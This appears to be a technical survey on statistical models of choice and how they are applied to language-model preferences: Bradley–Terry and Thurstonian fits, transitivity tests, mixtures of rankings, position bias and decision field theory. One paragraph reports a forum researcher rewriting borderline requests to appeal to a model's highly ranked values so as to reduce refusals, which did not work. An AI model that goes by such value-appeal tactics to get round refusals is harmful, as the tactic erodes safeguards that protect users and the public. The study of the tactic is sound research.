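Suppose that 60% of chains leave A's logit 3 above B's and the other 40% leave it 3 below. At temperature 1, the model answers A in 59% of runs. If the model instead chose A with the same probability in a single draw, the logit gap would be 0.37, and halving the temperature would raise A's share to about 67%. With the chains, halving the temperature of the answer token alone raises A's share only to 60%, because most of the randomness lies in which chain the model writes. Lowering the temperature for the whole run can change which option the model picks most often, as in the earlier example of a chain with three possible openings.

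A researcher can still use the logarithm of each measured choice probability as a score. Gumbel errors added to those scores will reproduce the data for one temperature and one set of options. But the model never computed such scores, and they do not predict its choices at another temperature or when an option is added.

### Where the error enters

Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish two sources of error in people's choices between gambles. Response noise occurs after the person has valued the options, when they mistakenly pick the worse one. Preference noise is variation in the valuation itself, for example when someone is more cautious at one moment than at the next. A system may also sometimes ignore the scores and pick at random. If it does this with probability $e$ and there are $n$ options, its probability of choosing a given option changes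 from $p$ to $(1-e)\,p + e/n$.

Suppose a buyer compares laptops A and B on quality and price, and A's lead over B is $w$ times its quality advantage plus $1-w$ times its price advantage. The table gives the probability that the buyer chooses A when only one kind of error is present. The weight $w$ is 0.6, except in the preference noise column, where it varies uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. Response noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

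| A's advantage in quality, price | Average lead | Response noise | Preference noise | Random pick 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0.2 | 55% | 67% | 95% |
| +10, −10 | 2 | 88% | 67% | 95% |
| +0.2, +0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | 100% | 95% |

The effect of response noise depends only on the size of the lead. Under preference noise, making both differences ten times larger does not change how often A wins, because A still scores higher under the same weights. A laptop that is better on both counts always wins under preference noise, however small its advantage. Random picks lower the favourite's share by the same amount in every row.

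People sometimes choose an option that is plainly worse in every respect, which could not happen with preference noise alone. But Bhatia and Loomes note that people do this much less often than a model with only response noise predicts, so a realistic model of human choice needs both kinds of noise. The same is probably true of language models that reason, because randomly sampling the answer letter adds response noise, and chains of thought that stress different attributes act much like preference noise.

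Together, preference noise and response noise can reverse which option is chosen more often. In one of their examples, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and values $x$ dollars at $x^\alpha$. The certain $5 is better whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. With preference noise alone, where $\alpha$ varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, the person chooses the gamble 40% of the time. With response noise alone and $\alpha$ fixed at its average of 0.9, the person chooses it 43% of the time. With both, the gamble becomes the more common choice, at 53% by their calculation, because response noise often overturns a preference for the certain $5, which is only slightly better when $\alpha$ is low, but seldom overturns a preference for the gamble, which is far better when $\alpha$ is high.

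Fitting a model that assumes the wrong kind of error gives misleading scores. In simulations by Bhatia and Loomes, models that left out preference noise made risk-neutral people look risk-averse. Random picks also distort the scores in a Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 8 implies that a system will choose the lower-scored option about once in 3,000 choices, but a system that picks at random 10% of the time will choose it about 5% of the time. To match that rate, the fitted gap has to shrink to about 3.

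### Fitting one ranking to 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices of 23 language models, 18 of them open-weight. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers collected 20 answers per pair at temperature 1, ten with the outcomes in each order, and used the share of answers choosing each outcome as its choice probability.

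With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. By default the researchers tested $2N\log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes. Here that is about 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total, which still required about 180,000 answers per model. They began with random pairs in which every outcome had the same number of opponents, then fitted the model. They then chose a batch of untested pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, tested those, and refitted the model. Comparing similar outcomes is the most informative, because a 99% win rate against a weak opponent gives little information about an outcome's exact position. For the same number of queries, this method was more accurate than choosing pairs at random.

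Mazeika and colleagues held some pairs out of the fitting and checked how often the fitted scores predicted the model's majority choice on them. More capable models were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.76 between this accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also gave more one-sided answers and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models, while coin flips would produce a rate of 25%.

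For GPT-4o, the fitted scores predicted 92.0% of the held-back choices, and the more frequently chosen option in each pair received 90.3% of the answers on average. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on random answers as a control and got 50.3% and 58.7%. The second figure is above 50% because 20 random answers seldom split evenly, and the larger side gets 58.8% on average. GPT-4o's 90.3% is still well above this chance level of about 59%.

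The results are strong evidence that one ranking summarizes most of GPT-4o's majority choices on these outcomes. They are weaker evidence about how its choices vary, because a prediction counts as correct if it names the more frequent choice, even if the predicted split, such as 60 to 40, is wrong. Many pairs are also easy, such as $10 against $500,000. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers also tested how stable the scores were. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means correlated strongly across seven languages, small changes in wording and punctuation, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They also stayed stable when the question followed a long software engineering log. The correlation across temperatures was above 0.99. However, stretching all the scores uniformly doesn't change their correlation, so the choice probabilities could change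 a good deal even when the correlation is near 1.

### Objections to reading the scores as values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. One objection is that a model could produce a good fit just by absorbing common opinions, such as that reducing poverty is better than getting a kayak. The comparison with random answers can't rule this out. They reply that they use "utility" in its technical sense. If choices cover every pair of options and contain no cycles, some set of scores represents them, whatever their source. This reply defends the method but makes the conclusion more modest, because "values" then means little more than a consistent pattern in choices.

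Two further results suggest that the scores capture more than replies to one prompt. Linear predictors could predict the scores from the internal activations of large models, but not from those of small ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time. This supports using the scores to predict other behaviour, although the models named something else in a sizeable minority of cases.

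Another objection concerns position bias. GPT-4o often chose "A" in both orders when a choice was close, and averaging the orders turns this into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging both orders also improved the predictions for a wide range of models.

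A fixed bonus for first place would produce the same pattern. If being listed first adds 3 to an option's logit, the first option wins 95% of the time when the two are equally good, but an option that leads by 6 usually wins in either order. Averaging over the two orders would improve the fit in that case too, because it removes a bias that the Thurstonian model has no term for. The car example therefore shows that position matters most in close choices, but not that the model is expressing indifference. Indifference is also a poor explanation for the investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reversed its choice when the order was reversed, even when only one payment could arrive in time.

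The scores can also make a slight tendency look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve $a\ln N + b$ to GPT-4o's scores for saving $N$ lives in various countries, and report that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same $a$, a ten-to-one rate requires their $b$ values to differ by only $2.3a$. If $a$ were 0.1 and both standard deviations were 1, the model would favour Japan in just 56% of choices between equal numbers of lives. The researchers dropped cases where the curve fitted badly, but it can fit well even when the tendency is slight. Reports of such exchange rates should also give the choice probabilities for equal numbers of lives.

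Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a problem with comparing models. The prompts do not describe the rest of the world, so a model that assumes cancer already has a cure may give a low score to news of one. They say this caused little distortion in practice and suggest giving every model the same starting point.

Tim, a researcher posting on the forum LessWrong, fitted Bradley–Terry models to how language models handled nearly 44,000 requests that set one value against another. The scores correctly predicted which value won in 62.4% of held-back contests for o4-mini, the lowest result, and 88.1% for Grok-4, the highest. To test whether the scores also predicted behaviour in other settings, he ran longer conversations on 20 pairs of values with four models whose choices were relatively predictable. The rankings did better than chance at predicting which value would prevail, but were less reliable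 for GPT-4.1-mini. They only sometimes predicted differences between models.

Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. This did not reduce refusals overall, and he suggests that training may have taught the model something like fixed rules that override other values. A single score per value cannot represent such rules. The favourable results probably overstate how well the rankings would do on typical pairs, because they come from pairs selected for their large predicted differences.

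### Film rankings and repeatable errors

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. They applied the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. Of the 200 films, 80 appeared only on a list of critics' favourites, 80 only on a list of box-office hits, and 40 on both. Each model made 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs, at temperature 0 and with the two films in random order. All eight favoured the critics' films over the hits, in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons.

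When the researchers asked about the same pair of films ten times, the models gave their majority answer 95.9% to 100% of the time. Rankings from separate runs agreed less closely, with mean Spearman correlations from 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Haiku had the least stable ranking even though it never changed its answer in 400 repeat calls. Repeating an identical question would not detect the effects of comparing different pairs or changing the order of the options. Each run covered at most a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs, so two runs ranked the films from largely different comparisons. Position bias may also have contributed, since Haiku showed a strong bias in the tests on names and investments.

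In the four larger models, asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste gave similar rankings, with mean correlations of 0.843 to 0.884. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a ranking that correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. This difference is reasonable because the questions are different, but it means that a fitted score applies only to the question used to produce it. A score fitted to a model's answers about its own preferences would be a poor guide to what it recommends to users.

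Jee and Shaw then counted how often the majority choices formed circles, which violate a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. They compared these counts with counts from choices simulated using each AI model's fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with the same pairs and number of comparisons. Circles made up 3.8% to 12.7% of triples in the real data and 16.1% to 19.9% in the simulations. Every AI model's real choices were more consistent than Bradley–Terry predicts, and Jee and Shaw conclude that Bradley–Terry is a conservative approximation.

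The test is biased towards that conclusion, however, because the simulation draws a new random error for every answer, while the real models ran at temperature 0. A system that applied one strict ranking without error would produce no circles, but its simulation would produce some, because the fitting method keeps all score gaps finite and so allows occasional upsets. The sampling procedure adds to the effect by concentrating on closely matched films, for which the simulation's choices are nearly random.

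The circles that remain in the real data are therefore more informative than the comparison with the simulation. These models nearly always repeat their answers, so random draws cannot explain most of the circles. The order in which the films appeared could explain some of them. The rest would be stable choices that no single ranking can reproduce, and asking the same questions more often would not remove them.

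## Tests of whether one ranking is enough

Random draws could not explain some of the circles in the film study. A circle may mean that the model has no ranking of the options, or that it has several consistent rankings and its answers come from different ones.

Psychologists faced this problem when studying people. A chooser is transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people break this rule. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyzed his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of such violations was still lacking. When answers vary, researchers have to specify what transitivity requires of choice probabilities before they can test for it.

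### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and strong stochastic transitivity requires

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

The weak form holds for every triple exactly when the majority choices fit a single ranking, possibly with ties. The strong form also restricts the size of the majorities. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

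Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This holds under their definition, where every option's error comes from the same distribution. The probability of choosing A over C then depends only on the gap between their scores. If A, B and C are in descending order of score, that gap is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

Random utility models can violate strong transitivity when some options are noisier than others. Suppose options A, B and C have normal errors, with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. A beats B 99.98% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 99.98% of the time, but A does so only 63% of the time because C's error is large compared with A's lead. The scores still give one ranking, A, B, C, and the majority choices follow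 it. A violation of strong transitivity therefore does not show that an AI system has more than one ranking. The system may just be less consistent about some options than others, which the Thurstonian model fitted by Mazeika and colleagues allows.

Evidence in favour of transitivity needs care too. As Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out, a test that finds no violation may simply have too little data. Toyoda reverses the usual test by assuming that weak transitivity fails and asking whether the data are strong enough to reject that. Suppose three options fit a ranking, and the higher option wins the same share $p$ of $n$ comparisons in each pair. The test statistic is then

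$$2n\,\big[\,p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2-2p)\,\big]$$

and it has to exceed 4.23 at the 5% level. With shares of 60%, that takes 106 comparisons per pair. With shares of 90%, ten are enough. The threshold stays the same however many options there are, but a long list usually contains some close pairs, and those need the most samples.

### How consistent rankings produce a circle

Suppose a model draws one of three rankings with equal probability before each answer, then follows it without error: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Two of the three rankings place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so the model prefers the first option in each of these pairs with probability 2/3. Its majority choices over many samples therefore form a cycle, even though each answer follows a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

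A mixture of rankings can produce only mild circles. Consider the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". No ranking makes all three true, because they form a circle. No ranking makes all three false either, because their opposites form a circle in the other direction. Every ranking therefore makes one or two of them true. The sum of their probabilities is the average number of true statements, so in any mixture

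$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2$$

If the three probabilities are equal, each can be at most 2/3. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time would have a sum of 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Adding random error to each ranking doesn't raise this limit. A Bradley–Terry model with Gumbel errors already draws at random from all possible rankings, so a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is also a mixture of rankings.

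The table applies the three conditions to some examples.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No | No | No |

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) use two examples to show that weak transitivity and the mixture condition are independent. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probabilities 1, 1 and 0.5, its choices fit a single majority ranking but no mixture of rankings. With probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, they fit a mixture but no single majority ranking.

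With up to five options, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings if every triple obeys the limit. With more options, they must also meet further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues used a program to search for weights on all 5,040 rankings of their seven options.

### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one set of scores could explain the choices of their seven open-weight models. Two of their four tasks have right answers. They ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a question from the Moral Machine, an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars.

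They ordered each task's 50 items by Borda count. For every triple $i, j, k$ in that order, they calculated the shortfall from strong transitivity,

$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big)$$

and averaged it over all triples. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, give a shortfall of 0.1. Limited sampling produces some shortfall even when strong transitivity holds. To allow for this, they fitted a curve that makes each choice probability depend only on the gap between two Borda counts, and then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task.

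Pooling different prompts could create such violations, so they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The violations remained, but their size varied widely. The median excess over the simulated shortfall was 0.0002 (0.02 percentage points) for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 (9.2 percentage points) for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Both count as rejections, but the first is too small to matter to anyone using the ranking.

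Unequal noise could explain some of the violations, but not all. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This cycle violates weak transitivity, and normally distributed errors around fixed scores can't produce such a violation, whatever their standard deviations.

Option labels are a more awkward problem. Chawla and colleagues' published procedure draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every repetition of that pair. If a model favors some letters, this biases every repetition in the same direction, so taking more samples does not average the bias out. Fixing the wording and order does not remove it either. In the extreme case where the letters decide every choice among three equally good items, the choices form a circle (such as first over second,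 second over third, and third over first) a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues describe a check for label effects but concentrate on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every sample would remove the doubt about labels.

Their preferred explanation is a mixture. For each answer, the statistical model draws one of up to five sets of scores, where set $k$ has probability $\pi_k$. It then picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

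$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in set $k$. The random picks represent cases where a language model declines to choose or says it is choosing at random.

To summarize the weights, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of rankings,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

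Two equally likely rankings give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. The table shows their estimates.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
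| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit put nearly all the weight on one ranking. At the other extreme, values close to 5 may mean that more rankings were needed than the procedure allowed. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five. Four of the fits in the table also failed the usual checks that the calculation had settled on an answer.

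A single ranking can fit poorly even when the effective number is 1. Gemma 4 31B has a value of 1.00 on the Moral Machine, yet its choices violated strong transitivity in all eight combinations of wording and order, with a median excess of 0.033. The fitting procedure could have used four more rankings but did not, so the violations do not come from a mixture of the kind that Chawla and colleagues propose.

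To check whether the mixture was overfitting, they divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the statistical models to four groups and predicted the choice probabilities in the fifth. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most combinations, with or without random picks. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though OLMo 3 7B had effective numbers of 3.49 and 4.86 there. A high effective number by itself is therefore weak evidence that one ranking is not enough, since the extra rankings may add little to the predictions.

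Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", trained on text from millions of authors with incompatible values. Human answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas give this idea some support. The main ranking in those answers, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking on the same dilemmas resembles the main human one (correlation 0.68).

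City populations fit the idea less well. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking puts Denver, the 19th-largest city, in 41st place, while two other rankings put it third. Conflicting values can't explain this difference, because population is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call it structured confusion, and they are surely right. But the same formula produced both results, so the number of rankings alone cannot distinguish a conflict of values from unreliable memory. Telling them apart would require reading the reasoning behind the answers or examining the model's internal activations, as Chawla and colleagues suggest.

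Chawla and colleagues ran the test within fixed wordings and orders, but they fitted the mixture model to answers pooled over all eight combinations. If a model ranked jokes one way when the prompt cast it as a comedian and another way when it didn't, the pooled data would show two rankings. A user who always sent the same prompt would see only one of them.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues avoided pooling by using one prompt wording and testing each group of scenarios separately in each presentation order. They took seven principles from psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question describes violations of two principles and asks which is morally worse. In one pair, a driver swerves to hit a squirrel, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for the rival team.

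The researchers took scenarios from an existing collection and grouped them into six blocks, from most to least severe. Each block has one scenario for each principle, which makes 21 pairs. Each of the five models answered every pair in two presentation orders, giving 12 sets of 21 questions per model and 60 sets in total. All models answered with a single digit and with reasoning switched off, so the researchers could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly instead of estimating them from repeated samples. Sampling error therefore cannot explain a violation.

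Each set of options was checked against three conditions. The first, weak transitivity, requires a single ranking that matches the model's majority choice in every pair. The second requires a single ranking where the model chooses the higher-ranked option at least 90% of the time in every pair. The third requires only that some mixture of rankings fits the model's choices.

| Model | Single majority ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
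|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

A single majority ranking passed in 36 out of 60 cases, which is a high score, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the conditions failed. With 21 pairs, there are about 2.1 million patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking, so a model that settled each pair by a coin flip would hardly ever pass. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study, also found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, with violations only in the versions tuned for chat or instructions.

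The rankings were much less stable than that score suggests. Reversing the order of the two scenarios in each question changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Only two comparisons, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same full ranking in both orders.

The total of 26 counts small and large changes equally. In GPT-5.2's first block, two adjacent values, sanctity and authority, swapped places and nothing else moved, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.90. In Gemini's fifth block, 20 of the 21 majority choices flipped, and tau is −0.90. Physical care fell from first place to last, and loyalty rose from last to first.

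A reversal like Gemini's suggests that the ranking may have little to do with morality. If every question presents its scenarios in the order of one master list of principles, a model that always picks the first scenario will make choices that fit that list perfectly. Reversing the order of the scenarios in every question will produce an equally perfect ranking in the opposite direction. Both sets would pass the test for a single majority ranking. Some of the 36 passes may therefore reflect position bias, and a set is evidence of a moral ranking only if the ranking stays the same when the order is reversed.

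A different problem with the mixture condition is that very small departures can violate it. GPT-5.2's fourth block gave the same decisive ranking in both orders, but one of the two sets still failed the mixture test. To see how, suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99% of the time. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.01 = 2.008, just over the limit of 2, though in practice the model has one ranking. The paper has a blank placeholder where the mixture test's numerical tolerance should be, so the 47 failures could include trivial ones. Reporting the size of each violation would be more informative than counting passes.

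### What averaging does

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models fitted both a single majority ranking and a mixture of rankings, while Llama 4 fitted neither. Gemini's averaged probabilities fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets had. The four majority rankings all put physical care first and loyalty last, and differed only slightly in between.

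Averaging can turn a failure into a fit because violations in opposite directions cancel. The table gives an example with three options.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Circle |
| Set 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Circle in the other direction |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | A, B, C |

The sum around the circle is 2.7 for Set 1 and 0.6 for Set 2, so no mixture fits either set. The average of the two sets has a sum of 1.65, which a mixture can produce, and this average yields a ranking that neither set contains.

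If every set fits some mixture, their average fits the combination of those mixtures. Averaging can therefore create a fit to the mixture condition, but it can't remove one that every set has. It can remove a single majority ranking, as Wasson and colleagues show with an example in which two sets each have a majority ranking but the majority preferences in their average form a circle.

They also write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the individual sets. Their detailed results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block. The claim is true of DeepSeek and Grok, and also of Gemini, but DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from the ranking in one of their individual sets by a single swap of neighbours. With 5,040 possible rankings, a near miss like this is not very surprising. Gemini is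 better evidence that averaging can create structure, because none of its individual sets gave a fit but its averaged data gave a good one.

Averaging over both presentation orders is still the standard correction for position bias, and researchers need it to measure a model's overall tendency. But it is a mistake to assume that the model applies the averaged ranking to each question. A user presents the options in only one order, and Gemini's answer may then be close to the reverse of the published ranking.

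The averages also combine scenarios that differ in content. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that human raters judged the physical-care scenario worse than the loyalty scenario in every block. The models may therefore have put physical care first and loyalty last because of those particular scenarios rather than the principles behind them. Because the averages are taken over both severity and order, they also don't show which of the two contributed more to the shared ranking.

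### Why the two studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that several rankings describe language models better than one, but Wasson and colleagues find little evidence that mixtures of rankings describe them at all. A more flexible mixture can't resolve this conflict, because Wasson and colleagues tested the most general kind, which allows any rankings with any weights. Bradley–Terry mixtures are a special case, so they would also fail in the 47 sets where the general mixture failed, even with hundreds of components. Every random utility model with a single set of scores would fail there too, including those with unequal noise.

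The results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture with a single ranking, and a mixture can fit better than a single ranking and still fit badly. In the earlier example, a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time. The closest that one Bradley–Terry model can get is 50% for each pair, with a mean squared error of 0.16. A mixture can get to 67%, which cuts the error to 0.05. But it still predicts a modest preference where the actual one is strong, and more data would not close the gap.

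Pooling may also have made the mixture fit better. Chawla and colleagues combined four wordings and two orders before fitting, and Wasson and colleagues show that a mixture can fit combined data even when it fits none of the component sets. Fitting the Bradley–Terry mixture separately to each wording and order would test this. The existing answers should be enough, though each fit would use fewer samples.

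How each study obtained its answers also matters. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete replies, and some of their models reasoned first. Sampling a chain of thought could amount to picking one of several rankings, for instance if one chain focuses on the pedestrians' age and another on their social status. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities before any token was sampled, so a ranking could not be picked this way within a question. They leave open whether deliberation would add transitive structure.

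The two studies also have no model in common. Huang and colleagues found that models agreed little even on the most probable options for travel, restaurants and consumer products, so some disagreement between studies of different models is expected.

A third study supports the negative result with newer models and a larger test. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among Apple Watches. They built 8,807 menus from 18 watches: every pair, every group of three, and 3% of the groups of each larger size. Each model answered each menu 2,000 times, with the watches randomly reordered each time. There are 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings of 18 watches, too many to list, but their method tested all of them in about two minutes per model. It rejected the hypothesis that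 the choices came from a mixture of rankings for both models, with p-values that round to 0.000.

The random order makes this result stronger because the choice probabilities are averages over many orders, and averaging can only help a mixture of rankings to fit. A model that ignored the watches and always took the first one listed would choose each watch equally often and would pass, so simple position bias cannot explain the rejection. Unlike pairs, the menus also test whether adding a watch changes the choice among the others. In a mixture of rankings, adding an option can reduce how often an existing one is chosen but never increase it.

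The size of the violations is harder to judge. GPT-6 Luna's choices were at a distance of 13.4 from the nearest mixture and DeepSeek's were at 7.2, so DeepSeek came closer to a mixture. Because these distances combine thousands of menus, they don't show how far off a typical choice was. With 2,000 answers per menu, the test can also detect departures too small to matter to a shopper.

If neither one ranking nor a mixture of rankings fits, the model may be comparing each pair separately. Chawla and colleagues list comparison on several attributes as another known source of circles but do not pursue it. Suppose a model judges laptops by speed, price and battery life, and picks whichever wins on more of the three. Laptop A ranks first on speed, second on price and third on battery life. B ranks third, first and second, and C ranks second, third and first. A then beats C, C beats B, and B beats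 A, each by two attributes to one. Because the rule involves no randomness, the model would give these answers every time, and the sum around the circle would be 3. No mixture of rankings could reproduce these choices.

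## Models in which preference builds up during deliberation

Comparing laptops on speed, price and battery life takes several steps, but the models described so far give each choice a probability that does not depend on how many steps the system deliberates for. In the models that follow, preference builds up as the system considers one attribute after another, so the favoured option can change before the system chooses.

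The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed one of these models, decision field theory, in the early 1990s for choices between two options. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend extended it to any number of options in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (2001). They wanted to explain human choices, but the equations apply to any system that weighs attributes over time.

### Decision field theory step by step

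At each step, attention falls on one attribute at random. The decision maker compares the options on that attribute and adds the result to what remains of its earlier preferences:

$$P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + C\,M\,W(t+1)$$

$P(t)$ is the preference state at step $t$, a column with one number for each option. $M$ holds the options' values, with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. $W(t+1)$ gives the attention on each attribute at step $t+1$. In the simplest version, it has a 1 for the attribute under consideration and a 0 for the others, and each attribute has a fixed probability of receiving the 1.

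The contrast matrix $C$ has 1 on the diagonal and $-1/(n-1)$ everywhere else, where $n$ is the number of options, so it subtracts the average value of an option's competitors from the option's own value. The product $CMW$ is therefore each option's advantage or disadvantage at that moment, which Roe and colleagues call its valence.

$S$ is the feedback matrix. Its diagonal entries set the share of each preference that carries over to the next step, from 0 (only the latest comparison counts) to 1 (perfect memory). The off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and make the options compete, more strongly when the options are more similar.

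An example from Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, shows the steps. It has three options and two attributes, which we can think of as the quality and price of laptops:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 4.9 & 1.1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Laptops A and B are high-quality and expensive, and C is low-quality and cheap. Attention falls on quality 60% of the time and on price 40% of the time, so the average values are 3.40 for A, 3.38 for B and 2.60 for C. When attention is on quality, A's valence is its quality score of 5 minus the average of the other two scores, 4.9 and 1, which gives 2.05. The valences of B and C are 1.90 and −3.95. When attention is on price, all three valences change sign. The table shows the preference state over three steps, starting from zero,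 with a memory of 0.9 and no competition.

| Step | Attention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 2.05 | 1.90 | −3.95 |
| 2 | Price | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Quality | 1.87 | 1.73 | −3.59 |

The leader changes twice in three steps, although the values in $M$ stay the same. Another run with a different sequence of attention could have C ahead at step 3.

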